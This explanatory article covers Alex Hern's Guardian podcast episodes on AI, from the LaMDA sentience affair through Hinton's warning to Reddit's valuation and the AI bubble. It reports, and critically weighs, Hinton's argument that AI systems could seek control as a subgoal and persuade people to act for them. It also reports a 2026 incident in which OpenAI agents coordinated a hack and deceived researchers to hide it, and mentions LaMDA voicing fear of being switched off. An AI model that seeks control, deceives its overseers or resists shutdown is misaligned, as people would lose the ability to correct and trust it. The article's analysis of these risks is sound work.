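# Alex Hern on the Guardian's Today in Focus podcast: explaining AI in 2023 and 2024

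## The podcast, the guest and the episodes on record

*Today in Focus* is a weekday news podcast from the British newspaper the Guardian. Each episode covers one story. A presenter introduces the subject and questions a guest, usually the Guardian reporter who covers it. Alex Hern, then the paper's UK technology editor, was the guest on several episodes about artificial intelligence (AI). Four of these, from 2022 to 2024, are on record: one about a Google engineer who thought a chatbot was conscious, one about a warning from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, and two about what AI companies and their data are worth.

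### The format

Podcast directories list the Guardian's *Today in Focus* as a "topical, deep dive, explainer". Most of its main episodes from 28 March to 5 July 2024 ran between 20 and 35 minutes. The shortest, on Georgia's "foreign agents" law, lasted just over 20 minutes, and the longest, a profile of the Labour leader Keir Starmer, lasted more than 46. During that summer's general election campaign, the podcast also carried ten-minute bulletins called "Election Extra". Episodes were of similar length in 2026, with a median of 26 minutes, although the Guardian had by then added a ten-minute evening edition.

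The Guardian publishes a short description with each episode, which the directories copy. It summarises the story in two or three sentences, often with a question, and then names the reporter ("Julian Borger reports"). It rarely gives the reporter's argument, but occasionally describes part of the conversation. In the description for 10 May 2024, for example, the political correspondent Kiran Stacey "tells Helen Pidd", one of the presenters, what a run of election losses meant for the prime minister.

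These descriptions are the main evidence for Hern's appearances, and no full transcript of any of the four AI episodes has been found. The descriptions establish the date, subject and guest of each episode, but not most of what Hern said. An episode's title is not a reliable guide to the guest's opinion either, since a title such as "What is Reddit really worth?" doesn't show how the guest answered the question.

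### Alex Hern and his AI episodes

Hern covered technology at the Guardian for 11 years and then became AI writer at *The Economist*, according to his SXSW London speaker biography, *Alex Hern*. In December 2019 he joined Jordan Erica Webber on the last episode of *Chips with Everything*, the Guardian's technology podcast, to look back on the decade's technology stories. He also covered subjects other than AI on *Today in Focus*. On 13 March 2024 he explained how a hack led to the fall of LockBit, a criminal operation that supplied tools for stealing companies' data and holding it to ransom.

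The evidence for the four AI episodes is uneven. An archived copy of the Guardian's *Today in Focus* page from 26 June 2022 includes the earliest episode's description but not its title or date. The title comes from a repost, *Artificial intelligence*, on the blog of the Lifeboat Foundation, an American nonprofit. The 2024 list gives the day, title and length to the second of the episode about Reddit, a discussion site whose users write and moderate its content.

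| Date | Subject | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 (day unknown) | "Artificial intelligence: conscious or just very convincing?", on Google's chatbot LaMDA | Description from the Guardian; title from the Lifeboat Foundation |
| 9 May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton's warning about AI | Description, with date, subject and guest |
| 2 April 2024 | "What is Reddit really worth?" | Title, description and length (28:44) from the Guardian |
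| 8 August 2024 | Whether AI is a bubble, meaning a rise in investment and prices beyond what later earnings can justify | Description, with date, subject and guest |

Unlike the others, the Reddit episode has a description that does not mention AI. It covers the site's lack of profit, its unpaid moderators and its stock market listing. The episode is relevant to AI because developers were paying for the text that Reddit's users had written.

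Hern may have made other appearances. His name appears only twice in the almost complete descriptions for 22 February to 5 July 2024, for the episodes on LockBit and Reddit. The evidence for 2023 is weaker because the directory lists include titles and dates but not guests. No episode between 9 March and 3 April 2023, or from 26 June to 21 July, has an AI title. The Guardian released "Is artificial intelligence getting out of control?" on 12 April, but its guest is not listed.

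The timing of that April episode suggests that its background was an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had written about the letter in the Guardian ten days earlier. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *AI has much to offer humanity. It could also wreak terrible harm* (2023) says that hundreds of prominent AI researchers signed the letter, which asked for a pause on "giant AI experiments", after OpenAI launched GPT-4. Hern would have been an obvious guest for such a story, but that is a guess. He may also have made other appearances in the periods these lists leave out: May and June 2023, late July 2023 to mid-February 2024, and the months after 5 July 2024.

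### Episodes with other guests

People other than the technology editor explained several of the big chatbot stories of the period.

The Guardian released an early episode, "Are chatbots coming for your job?", on 17 February 2023, but the directory list gives only its title and date, so the guest may or may not have been Hern. A week later Chris Stokel-Walker, a technology journalist who contributed to the paper's TechScape newsletter, explained the unsettling replies of Microsoft's new Bing chatbot on a different podcast, in *The AI chatbot* (2023).

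In November 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sacked its chief executive, Sam Altman, then rehired him within days after staff threatened to quit. Blake Montgomery explained what happened in the Guardian's *He's back* (2023), a 30-minute episode released on 24 November.

In March 2024 the podcast ran three episodes of *Black Box*, a separate Guardian series on AI by Michael Safi, who was also one of the presenters of *Today in Focus*. The Guardian lists them as "The collision" (1 March), "The connectionists" (8 March) and "The hunt for ClothOff" (11 March). For the last, Safi had spent six months trying to find out who ran a company that makes deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings). "The connectionists" is easy to confuse with Hern's episode of May 2023 because Geoffrey Hinton is the central figure in both. Safi's episode tells how Hinton set out to understand the brain and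 ended up helping to invent a technology that its makers do not fully understand.

The Guardian also has a science podcast, *Science Weekly*, which is not included in the count of Hern's *Today in Focus* episodes. When ChatGPT was new, John Naughton described how it worked in the Guardian's *How will ChatGPT transform creative work?* (2023). Hern appeared on *Science Weekly* on 29 May 2024, when he discussed a week of AI news with the presenter Madeleine Finlay in the Guardian's *Election risks, safety summits and Scarlett Johansson* (2024). The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, had just published a report on how AI could influence elections. Governments and companies had met in Seoul for the second global AI summit. OpenAI was in a dispute with the actor Scarlett Johansson over Sky, one of ChatGPT's voices, which the episode description mistakenly calls a chatbot.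 Listeners compared the voice with her character in *Her*, a film about a man who falls in love with a computer program.

### Three terms

A **neural network** is a program made of many simple connected units, which learns by adjusting the strength of the connections. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from other units by the strength of the connection it came through, adds up the results and passes on a signal that depends on the total. With inputs x₁, x₂, … and strengths w₁, w₂, …, the total is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, usually plus a constant. The idea comes from the brain. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton similarly describes a brain cell as giving a strength to every incoming "ping" and sending out a ping of its own if the input is enough. The program sets the strengths itself during training. It compares the network's output with the desired one, shifts every strength slightly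 in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

A **large language model** is a neural network that developers train on a great deal of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT runs on one. Given the text so far, the model outputs a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might follow. To write a reply, ChatGPT picks a likely continuation, adds it to the text and repeats the prediction until the reply is complete. Developers usually train the model further on examples of good conversation, so that it answers a question instead of adding a second one, which could be just as plausible a continuation.

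**Existential risk** is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of human control over the future. Its permanence separates it from other serious harms. A chatbot that spreads falsehoods or puts people out of work may do great damage, but people could still recover. Hinton's concerns include existential risk, as is clear from the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*.

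### The forerunner: LaMDA, June 2022

Hern's first AI episode on record came out before most people had used a large language model. It was about LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), a system Google used to build chatbots. *LaMDA Comes Alive?* explains that, besides continuing a conversation, the model could request a search, process the results, and then either reply or request another search.

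Blake Lemoine, a software engineer in Google's Responsible AI group, was one of the people testing LaMDA's chatbots for hate speech and other toxic output. While doing this, he came to believe that the model was sentient, or capable of feelings and experiences. He submitted an argument for his view with transcripts of nine conversations between the model and Google researchers. In one of them, the chatbot discussed its rights and wrote that it feared being turned off. The Observer columnist Kenan Malik opened his essay on the affair, *Fantasy Fears and Real Issues* (2022), with the chatbot's most widely quoted line, "I am, in fact, a person".

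Google put Lemoine on leave in early June, and according to Miriam Gorr in *AI & Human Interaction*, the Washington Post published the story on 11 June. The summary that the Lifeboat Foundation (2022) posted links the suspension to Lemoine's claim and to his putting the chatbot's "thoughts" online, but notes that Google's stated reason was a breach of confidentiality. According to *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, Lemoine had found LaMDA a lawyer to argue that it had a right to exist, and had also talked to a member of the US House.

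Lemoine's best evidence was the conversation itself, which reads fluently, but a large language model would be likely to produce such a conversation whether or not it felt anything. Its training text comes from people, who have feelings and often write about them, and who have also written many stories about machines that fear being switched off. A program that has learned to continue such text can produce a moving paragraph about fear because people write such paragraphs at that point in a conversation. CBC's *Did Google make conscious AI?* similarly describes LaMDA as a program that mimics speech by predicting words related to its prompts.

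An observation supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose, for illustration, that a sentient LaMDA would talk about its feelings in 90% of such conversations, and a LaMDA without feelings would do so in 80%. Hearing it talk about its feelings should then multiply the odds of sentience by 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. Odds of 1 to 100 would hardly change, rising to roughly 1.1 to 100.

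We believe people who say they have feelings, even though they learned the words from others, because we have more evidence than their words. A baby cries before it can talk, and an adult who reports pain has a nervous system like the listener's own. With LaMDA, the words were the only evidence. This doesn't prove that LaMDA felt nothing. If what a program says is a poor sign of whether it has feelings, that applies to its denials too, and we have to look at other evidence, such as how the system works inside.

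The published transcript has a further weakness as evidence. In the introduction to *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (2022), Lemoine explains that he and a collaborator interviewed LaMDA over several sessions and joined them into one. They edited their own prompts for readability and marked where they did so, but left LaMDA's responses unedited. The model bases each response on the prompt before it, so a reader who sees an edited prompt cannot tell exactly what LaMDA was responding to. The prompts also set a tone. Near the start, LaMDA introduces itself as an "automatic language model". A moment later, Lemoine invites it to collaborate on a project, as one might invite a colleague, and it answers like an interested colleague.

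CBC reported that many in the field thought Lemoine was mistaken, and that some worried the argument about sentience was drawing attention away from Google's control of the technology and from how easily it can fool people. The headline of Malik's column was a call to forget sentience and worry about AI copying human bias. In *How Google's chatbot works*, an episode of the Guardian's *Science Weekly* released on 16 June 2022, the AI researcher Kate Crawford explained to Ian Sample why there was no need to worry about the inner life of software "for now".

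That was Crawford's answer, and it would be a mistake to attribute it to Hern. According to its description, the *Today in Focus* episode covered recent developments in AI and how a Google employee "became convinced" that a chatbot was sentient. The wording stops short of endorsing Lemoine's belief, and the title contrasts "conscious" with "just very convincing", but neither records Hern's own view. It is also unclear who presented the episode. The archived page lists Anushka Asthana as host, though the Guardian had announced Safi and Nosheen Iqbal as new presenters in July 2021. The episode had appeared by 26 June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and gave the general public access to the kind of conversations that had persuaded Lemoine.

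## May 2023: Geoffrey Hinton's warning

On 9 May 2023, *Today in Focus* spent about half an hour on Geoffrey Hinton, drawing on Hern's interview with him. Hinton, then 75, had helped develop the neural network training methods that ChatGPT depends on. He had just left Google, and he now feared that AI could threaten humanity's existence. There is no transcript of what he told Hern, but he explained his fears to several other reporters and audiences that month.

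### A change of mind

The New York Times broke the news of Hinton's departure from Google on 1 May. In The Spectator's *‘We may be history’* (2023), he said he left because he was finding technical work harder at his age, because his praise for Google would be more credible from outside, and because anyone who works for an organisation censors themselves a little. He thought Google had behaved responsibly by holding back its chatbots until competition from Microsoft and OpenAI left it no choice. According to the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, he expressed regret for his work in a statement to the New York Times, but he told The Spectator that he didn't really have regrets, because until very recently the benefits had looked certain and the risks distant.

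Hinton had changed his opinion of the brain. For 49 of his 50 years in the field, he had assumed that brains were better than the computer models that imitated them. He was shocked by PaLM, a Google language model that could explain why a joke was funny, and by what he learned from his work on saving energy. Digital computers use a lot of power and need precisely made parts, but different machines can run exactly the same computation. According to the summary of his 25 May lecture in CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), analogue hardware could learn on very little power by exploiting the quirks of its own components. But hardware with different quirks could make little direct use of what it learned, and brains have the same limitation. Hinton told a panel at CBMM, the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines at MIT, that he had "suddenly realized" in spring 2023 that digital networks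 might be the better form of intelligence. He thought they could not have evolved because they need so much energy.

### How copies share what they learn

A neural network's knowledge lies in the strengths of its connections, which are stored as numbers. Developers can copy these numbers to a second machine, which then behaves exactly like the first. They can also train each copy on different material and combine the results. Hinton later described this step on the Big Technology Podcast, in remarks quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*. Each copy calculates how to change its connection strengths to absorb its data. The copies then exchange these changes, and all of them apply the average.

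In an example with invented numbers, a certain connection has a strength of 0.50 in each of three copies. The first copy trains on chemistry and computes a change of +0.04, the second trains on law and computes −0.01, and the third trains on cookery and computes +0.03. The average is (0.04 − 0.01 + 0.03)/3 = 0.02, so all three copies move the connection to 0.52. They do the same for every other connection. Each copy has then learned something from all three subjects, although it has trained on only one.

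People cannot share knowledge this way, because a chemist's connection strengths would be useless in a lawyer's brain. The chemist has to put what she knows into words, and the lawyer has to learn from them. Hinton told the BBC that the copies were like 10,000 people who all automatically knew whatever any one of them learned. At MIT Technology Review's EmTech Digital conference on 3 May, he contrasted this with the "long, painful process" of teaching someone quantum mechanics, according to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. He later estimated that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits. If a spoken sentence carried 100 bits, the same exchange would take ten billion sentences. This comparison overstates the machines' advantage, since a good sentence can convey a general idea that a network might need thousands of examples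 to learn.

Hinton concluded from this that digital systems could come to know far more than any person. He compared a doctor who has seen a thousand patients with one who has seen 100 million. If a disease affects one person in two million, the first doctor will almost certainly never see a case, while the second will have seen about 50 and may have noticed what they have in common.

The copies do share what they learn, but Hinton's word "instantly" makes this sound easier than it is. Under simple averaging, a change that comes from only one copy in 10,000 shrinks to a ten-thousandth of its size, so a single unusual fact may have almost no effect until it has appeared in training many times. The sharing also takes place during training. Developers normally keep a chatbot's connection strengths fixed while the public uses it, so two copies of ChatGPT talking to two people do not learn from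 each other. Hinton also told the BBC that GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, far exceeded a person in general knowledge but was not as good at reasoning.

### From knowledge to control

Faster learning does not give a system goals, so Hinton's argument also depends on subgoals, the intermediate aims that serve a larger one, as buying flour serves baking a cake. He expected people to let AI systems create their own subgoals because that makes the systems more efficient. Programmers had already begun doing this. *T for Transformer*, Taylor's essay for the London Review of Books that spring, described early agents, programs that use a language model to set goals and act on them online. Taylor thought the achievements of one agent, BabyAGI, were "rather trivial".

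Control is a useful subgoal for almost any purpose. Hinton's example in The Spectator was a baby in a high chair who drops a spoon, watches his mother pick it up and drops it again. The baby is learning to control his mother, which will help him get other things he wants. An AI system could seek money, computing power or access to other machines for the same reason, whether its task was to cure a disease or sell shoes, and it would not need to hate anyone or even have feelings to do so.

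Hinton argues that control would be useful to an AI system, but a system may still not seek it. A chess program would win more games if it took over more computers, but it can only move pieces on a board, and its training never rewarded anything else. Whether an AI system seeks control depends on which actions its developers allow, how long it works unsupervised, and whether its training rewarded results regardless of how it got them. Hinton's argument is weakest for a chatbot that answers a question and stops, and stronger for an agent with a long-term goal and internet access.

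His second argument was based on evolution. If several advanced AIs existed, the one that made the most copies of itself would replace the others, as a more infectious variant of a virus does, and being nice to people might not help it spread. This assumes that AIs control their own copying. In 2023, companies decided how many copies of a model to run, and they ran more of the models that customers liked. This favours systems that please people, which has its own dangers but is very different from what Hinton described.

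Hinton told the EmTech audience that a program could act in the world without hands, because a language model learns from "everything Machiavelli ever wrote" and one much cleverer than people could persuade them to act for it. He also struggled to find cases of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. The only example he could offer The Spectator was a baby and its mother, which shows that such control is possible if the more intelligent party cares about the other, as evolution has made mothers do. Hinton held out some hope of this for AI, telling the University of Toronto that people might manage to keep it benevolent, "but maybe not".

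When The Spectator asked how likely AI was to wipe out billions of people, Hinton at first declined to give a number. When pressed, he offered what he called a "very sloppy" version of an idea from the philosopher Blaise Pascal, that with two alternatives and very little understanding, you should say 50%. This rule is unreliable because the answer depends on how you divide up the possibilities. If the alternatives are that AI kills humanity or that it does not, each gets 50%. If the second is split into "people keep control" and "people survive but lose control", the probability of extinction falls to a third, though nobody has learned anything new. Hinton was expressing ignorance, and it would be wrong to quote his 50% as a forecast.

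### Objections from other researchers

Some researchers thought the danger was remote. Aidan Gomez had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, and now ran Cohere, an AI company in which Hinton had invested. According to O'Brien (2023), in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*, Gomez complained of fearmongering "detached from the reality" of what the models could do. He said that talk of models getting hold of nuclear weapons harmed practical policy efforts. Taylor's essay gives an idea of the limits Gomez had in mind. The language models of the time did not work through an answer before starting it, could not go back and begin again, and needed guidance through many logical problems. These limits were a good reason to doubt that the models were about to take over, but they did not reliably predict what later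 systems could do, because developers went on to train models that work through a problem before they answer.

Hinton agreed that chatbots were not yet more intelligent than people. He disagreed with Gomez largely about how fast that would change, and told The Spectator that it might take 20 years or only five. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* quotes his later comparison of people to the owner of a "very cute tiger cub", who had better worry about what happens when it grows up.

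Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, had shared the 2018 Turing Award, a leading prize in computer science, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He dismissed the idea of an AI takeover as "a projection of human nature on machines", as Digital Trends' *AI ‘godfather’ says fears of existential threat are overblown* reported. People want power partly because they evolved to want it, and nobody has to build that desire into a computer. This is a good reply to the assumption that intelligence brings ambition, but a weaker reply to Hinton's argument about subgoals, in which a system seeks control only because control helps with some other task. To rebut that argument, LeCun would have to show that developers can reliably give a system goals and limits that rule such methods out.

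Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected on different grounds, telling ABC News that much of the talk of extinction was "more rhetoric than grounded analysis". The institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023) reproduces her remark. Hinton's interviews that May do rely heavily on comparisons with babies, viruses and aliens who speak good English. The comparisons make his argument clear, but they are not evidence that AI systems behave this way, and there was little such evidence in 2023.

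Other critics thought the warning drew attention away from people AI was already harming. Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, told the Associated Press that Hinton was "skipping over" discrimination, hate speech and fake pornography of women "to worry about something farther off". She was also upset that he had not spoken out when Google forced out Timnit Gebru in 2020. Gebru had studied the dangers of large language models before most people had heard of them. Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023) describes the kind of result that worried her. When researchers tested GPT-2, a predecessor of ChatGPT's model, it completed "the man worked as" with a car salesman's job and "the woman worked as" with "a prostitute". Workers in Kenya, some paid as little as $1.32 an hour, had also suffered trauma from watching videos of murder and abuse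 so that ChatGPT could learn what to avoid.

Josh Cowls of the Oxford Internet Institute stressed another everyday problem in The Naked Scientists' *Godfather of AI steps down and 'regrets work'* (2023). He warned that a chatbot's conversational manner leads people to believe what it tells them. The presenter said ChatGPT had falsely told him that the astronomer Patrick Moore helped to found the programme.

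Hinton replied to these critics. He told CNN that Gebru's concerns were not "as existentially serious" as the possibility of AI taking over. When Rolling Stone asked whether he stood by that, he answered that bias and discrimination were happening now and needed urgent attention, but that being replaced by a more intelligent successor was a more serious threat to humanity. He said that he had never dealt with Gebru at Google and had kept quiet about her dismissal because colleagues he trusted disagreed about it.

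His ranking follows if you compare only the worst outcomes, since extinction is permanent, but not if you also consider how certain the harms are, because discrimination was already happening and the takeover was conjecture. The ranking also doesn't settle what regulators should work on next. Bengio took both kinds of harm seriously. He had spoken for years about job losses, automated weapons and biased data, and he told the Associated Press that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton, though more optimistic. Taylor notes that Hinton's interviews that spring also covered nearer dangers, including deepfakes and the loss of office jobs.

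### What the format could convey

A reporter can accurately tell listeners that Hinton fears for humanity whether or not the fear is justified. Hern's presence on the episode shows that he considered the warning worth explaining. The Guardian's description doesn't indicate whether he found it convincing. Nor does the fact that he did the interview himself, since reporters often question people they disagree with.

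The New York Times used a similar arrangement on its podcast The Daily, which lists its technology correspondent Cade Metz as the guest of its Hinton episode, although the attraction was Metz's conversation with Hinton. A reporter can explain a technical step in the scientist's argument, point out a weak one or mention who disagrees. But the listener also has to keep track of whose opinion each sentence expresses, which is harder than on a page with quotation marks.

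The description of Hern's episode puts Hinton's departure from Google and his fear for humanity first. Both are accurate, and they give the warning weight by presenting him as an insider who gave up his job and is frightened of his own invention. The description leaves out that he also left because of his age, that he praised Google, and that he expected AI to bring more benefits than risks in the short term. It also doesn't indicate how widely other experts shared his view. The Guardian's headline about his departure called him the "Godfather of AI", which suggests that he speaks for the field, but LeCun, who has an equal claim to the title, thought he was wrong.

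### Hinton's position by late 2026

Hinton has repeated the warning since then, but his estimates have varied. In one estimate, reported by Constantin (2026) in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, he put the risk of AI causing human extinction over the next few decades at 10% to 20%. The website If Anyone Builds It, for a 2025 book that argues for halting superhuman AI development, reports that his "independent personal assessment" is above 50%. "Independent" may mean his estimate before he allows for the opinions of less worried colleagues, which would explain the gap. He has also come to believe that AI may already be conscious, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025). Hern's LaMDA episode was about whether AI is conscious, but the argument about control does not depend on the answer.

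In September 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that Hinton's predictions had all been wrong and that the 10% to 20% figure was "not grounded on science". Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. That reply works if the risk is near 10%, which Huang disputed. A passenger could estimate the risk for a bus from past crashes, but no such record exists for superhuman AI. Huang's objection is also limited, because a risk can be large even if nobody can estimate it reliably.

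By then Hinton could cite incidents as well as comparisons. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents carried out a coordinated attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed further hacks in September, some of which took place after it had added safeguards. Hinton noted that the agents had been told to work out how to exploit a software flaw, and that they had worked together and deceived the researchers to hide what they did. This supports the step in his argument that was weakest in 2023, that agents can adopt harmful methods of their own in pursuit of a task and their developers may fail to stop them. Because people had given the agents a hacking task to begin with, it is not evidence that they wanted power for its own sake or meant to harm humanity.

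Hinton had also refined the argument about subgoals. That September, he told the Atlantic that a moderately intelligent AI asked to reduce carbon dioxide might decide to get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live better. More intelligence would therefore make us safer if the system's main concern was our wellbeing. At present, he said, its main concern is to achieve whatever goal it has.

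Hinton's view of what to do changed more than his view of the danger. In the week before Hern's episode, he called a pause in AI development "utterly unrealistic", according to Fortune (2023), and told the BBC he did not think people should stop developing it. In October 2026, he and Bengio were among about 400 scientists who called for a global organisation to write rules for containing AI models capable of hacking and to log each escape. He also wanted independent evaluators to test models, and he described good regulation as a steering wheel, not a brake. *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) nevertheless places him firmly among those who want to slow AI down. He told Kennedy in November that there was still a "significant chance" of AI exterminating humanity, and that people could do a lot to prevent it but were not doing nearly enough.

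## 2024: what AI companies and their data are worth

Hern's two AI episodes in 2024 were about money. On 2 April he reported on Reddit's stock market listing, and on 8 August he asked whether the billions invested in AI were paying off. The subjects overlap because the chatbots that investors were funding were trained partly on text that Reddit's users had written for free.

### Reddit's listing

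Reddit's shares began trading in New York on 21 March 2024, twelve days before the episode. The company and some of its shareholders had sold 22 million shares at $34 each. That price valued Reddit at $5.4 billion, or about $6.4 billion including stock options and similar awards, as Gould, Or and Roof reported in *Reddit prices IPO shares at $34* (2024). Investors had valued it at $10 billion in 2021.

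According to the Guardian's episode description, Reddit "has never made a profit", which is true of full years. It lost $159 million in 2022 and $91 million in 2023, when its revenue was $804 million. But the quarterly accounts in Reddit's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2024), prepared for investors, include a profit of $18.5 million for the last three months of 2023. Advertisers spend most at the end of the year, so that quarter is weak evidence that Reddit had become consistently profitable. Reddit had also made a small profit at the end of 2021, and then lost money for seven quarters in a row.

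The description also mentions Reddit's "army of unpaid moderators", volunteers who write and enforce each community's rules. Reddit warned investors that its business would suffer if too many of them left or disrupted the site. It set aside about 8% of the shares on offer for a group made up largely of users and moderators, who could sell them on the first day. But on WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum for amateur investors, thousands voted to promote a post about betting against the shares.

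### What the posts were worth

About 98% of Reddit's revenue came from advertising. The company hoped to earn more by licensing its archive of over a billion posts and 16 billion comments to AI developers. Much of Reddit is people asking and answering questions, which is useful training material for a chatbot. Reddit told investors that many of the leading models had already been trained on its content.

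In January 2024 Reddit signed data licensing contracts worth $203 million over two to three years, and it expected at least $66.4 million of that in 2024. According to the technology news site 404 Media, Reuters put Reddit's contract with Google at $60 million a year. That contract may be included in the $203 million.

The $66.4 million Reddit expected from selling access to its posts in 2024 was only about 8% of its 2023 revenue, but it mattered more to profits because the posts already existed and selling access would cost little. An extra $66.4 million in 2023, at no cost, would have cut Reddit's loss from $91 million to about $24 million.

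How much this added to the company's value depends on how long the income lasts. A standard formula values a yearly profit C, growing at a rate g for ever, at C/(r − g), where r is the yearly return that investors require. Suppose r is 10% and the licensing income is all profit:

| Assumption about licensing | Value | Share of $6.4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| It ends with the signed contracts | At most $203 million | 3% |
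| It stays at $66.4 million a year for ever | $664 million | 10% |
| It grows by 5% a year for ever | $1.33 billion | 21% |

Most of the value of Reddit's data therefore depended on future contracts. Buyers had a reason to renew, since people keep writing about events and products too recent to be in an older model's training data. But for a developer that has already trained on 18 years of posts, another year adds comparatively little.

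Reddit's control over its data was also less secure than the contracts suggest. Moderators make the archive more useful to buyers by removing spam and abuse, and they could stop. 404 Media thought many of Reddit's changes to the site over the previous year were meant to tighten its control and make money from users' data. A week before trading began, the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection and competition regulator, told Reddit it was looking into the sale of users' content for AI training, according to Axios' *FTC launches inquiry into Reddit's AI deals, ahead of IPO* (2024).

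No source shows whether Hern discussed any of this. He may well have, since the data deals had been in the news for weeks, but the episode description does not mention them.

By July 2026 Reddit was suing the AI company Anthropic, and Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, was claiming that Reddit made up a third of OpenAI's training set, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Huffman has an interest in a high figure. Even if he is right, Reddit's text might not account for a third of a model's value, because the model might learn much the same things from other sites.

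### Is AI a bubble?

Technology shares fell at the start of August 2024, and within days several podcasts considered whether AI was a bubble about to burst. On 2 August *Is the AI bubble about to pop?* (2024) discussed a report in which the investment bank Goldman Sachs doubted that generative AI, which produces text and images, would ever live up to its promise. On 12 August the description of *Is AI a bubble that's about to burst?* (2024) called the technology unprofitable and apparently "plateauing".

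Hern's 23-minute Guardian episode, *Is AI a bubble?* (2024), came out between them. According to its description, he reported on AI companies' recent problems and asked whether the investment was paying off. The programme's introduction lists jobs, machine-written books and a threat to humanity's existence among the hopes and fears around AI, but does not show which of these Hern shared.

High prices alone do not make a bubble, because later earnings may justify them. The formula used above for Reddit shows how much a company's value depends on expected growth. If investors require a 10% return and expect profits to grow by 8% a year for ever, a company is worth 50 times its yearly profit. If they expect growth of 3%, it is worth about 14 times. A price based on the higher forecast would have to fall by more than 70% if the lower one proved correct, even though the company was still growing.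 Since nobody knows what later earnings will be, nobody can prove that a boom is a bubble while it lasts. Sceptics can only work out how much revenue would justify the spending and ask whether companies are likely to earn it.

### The $600 billion sum

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, did this in June 2024 in Sequoia Capital's *AI’s $600B Question*. He started with Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, and doubled its expected sales twice:

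| Step | Yearly amount |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's forecast sales of data centre chips | $150 billion |
| Add the same again for energy, buildings and backup generators | $300 billion |
| Double it, so that businesses using the chips keep half their revenue as gross profit | $600 billion |

The forecast was Nvidia's projected sales for the last quarter of 2024, extended over a year, according to Foundation Capital's *The AI Hype*. Tom's Hardware's *AI industry needs to earn $600 billion per year* gives the previous year's sales for Nvidia's data centre business as $47.5 billion, less than a third of the forecast. Cahn's method gives $190 billion for sales of $47.5 billion, close to the $200 billion he had calculated in September 2023. The target had tripled in nine months because chip sales were growing so fast.

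Revenue was far behind. OpenAI was taking in $3.4 billion a year, up from $1.6 billion in late 2023, and Cahn knew of only a handful of other startups with sales approaching $100 million. He generously credited Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta with $10 billion a year each in new AI revenue, and six others, including Oracle and Tesla, with $5 billion each, for a total of $70 billion. Even after adding a few more companies, he found a gap of $500 billion.

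This rough sum probably overstates what the companies needed to earn at the time. The $600 billion is what one year's chip purchases must eventually bring in, and chips work for several years. If they last four, companies need to earn $150 billion a year from a single year's purchases. They need the full $600 billion a year only if they keep buying at the same rate and have four years' worth of chips to pay off at once. The total also includes a healthy profit, as $300 billion would cover the costs. And it misses benefits that companies do not record as AI revenue. Reddit, for instance, was using machine learning to decide which advertisements to show, and would have counted any gain from that as advertising income. These corrections do not close the gap, since even $150 billion was 44 times OpenAI's revenue.

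Some investors replied that data centres were like railways, which are built before the traffic arrives. Cahn partly agreed, but said the owner of the only line between two cities can charge a high price, whereas many companies rent out much the same computing power by the hour. Competition tends to push their prices down towards the cost of running the machines, as it does with airlines. Chips also go out of date faster than track. Nvidia's next chip, the B100, was expected to offer 2.5 times the performance for 25% more money. That is twice as much computing per dollar, so anyone renting out older chips would have to cut prices roughly in half to compete. This argument assumes that supply catches up with demand. Cahn thought the 2023 chip shortage was largely over, but he expected another when the B100 arrived.

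Foundation Capital, another venture capital firm, contrasted Cahn's $600 billion with a "$4.6T+ opportunity". If that were a yearly market, AI companies would need about 13% of it to reach his target. But the size of a market is only an upper limit on what sellers can earn from it. For example, a program that does $100 of office work may sell for $5 if several companies offer one.

### Profit, usefulness and danger

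Cahn expected AI to create "a huge amount of economic value" and thought a crash would mainly hurt investors, while startups would gain from cheap computing. As a venture capitalist looking for startups to fund, he had an interest in that view, but it is consistent, because AI products could work even if the companies that make them never earn back their spending. Whether the products are dangerous is a separate question.

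A technology can work well and still lose money for the people who paid to build it. Passengers benefit from cheap flights even when airlines make little from them. Axios' *Yes, AI is in a bubble. No, it's not just hype* (2025) similarly argued that AI could transform life and work despite a financial bubble. Companies can also make money, at least for a while, from technology that doesn't work well. Nvidia earns money when a customer buys its chips, whether or not the customer builds anything useful with them, and Reddit's licence fees do not depend on the quality of the resulting chatbot.

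Profits are an equally poor guide to danger. Hinton's argument about control depends on what AI systems can do and how much freedom people give them, and a company's accounts measure neither. If a developer goes bankrupt, its model is a file of numbers that someone else can buy and run. A weak model is unlikely to take control of anything, but it can still give bad medical advice or help someone make a deepfake.

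The answers do affect one another. A crash would leave less money for training larger models, which could slow progress and postpone some of the dangers. A company short of revenue might also release a product before testing it properly. But Hinton could still be right even if AI shares are overpriced.

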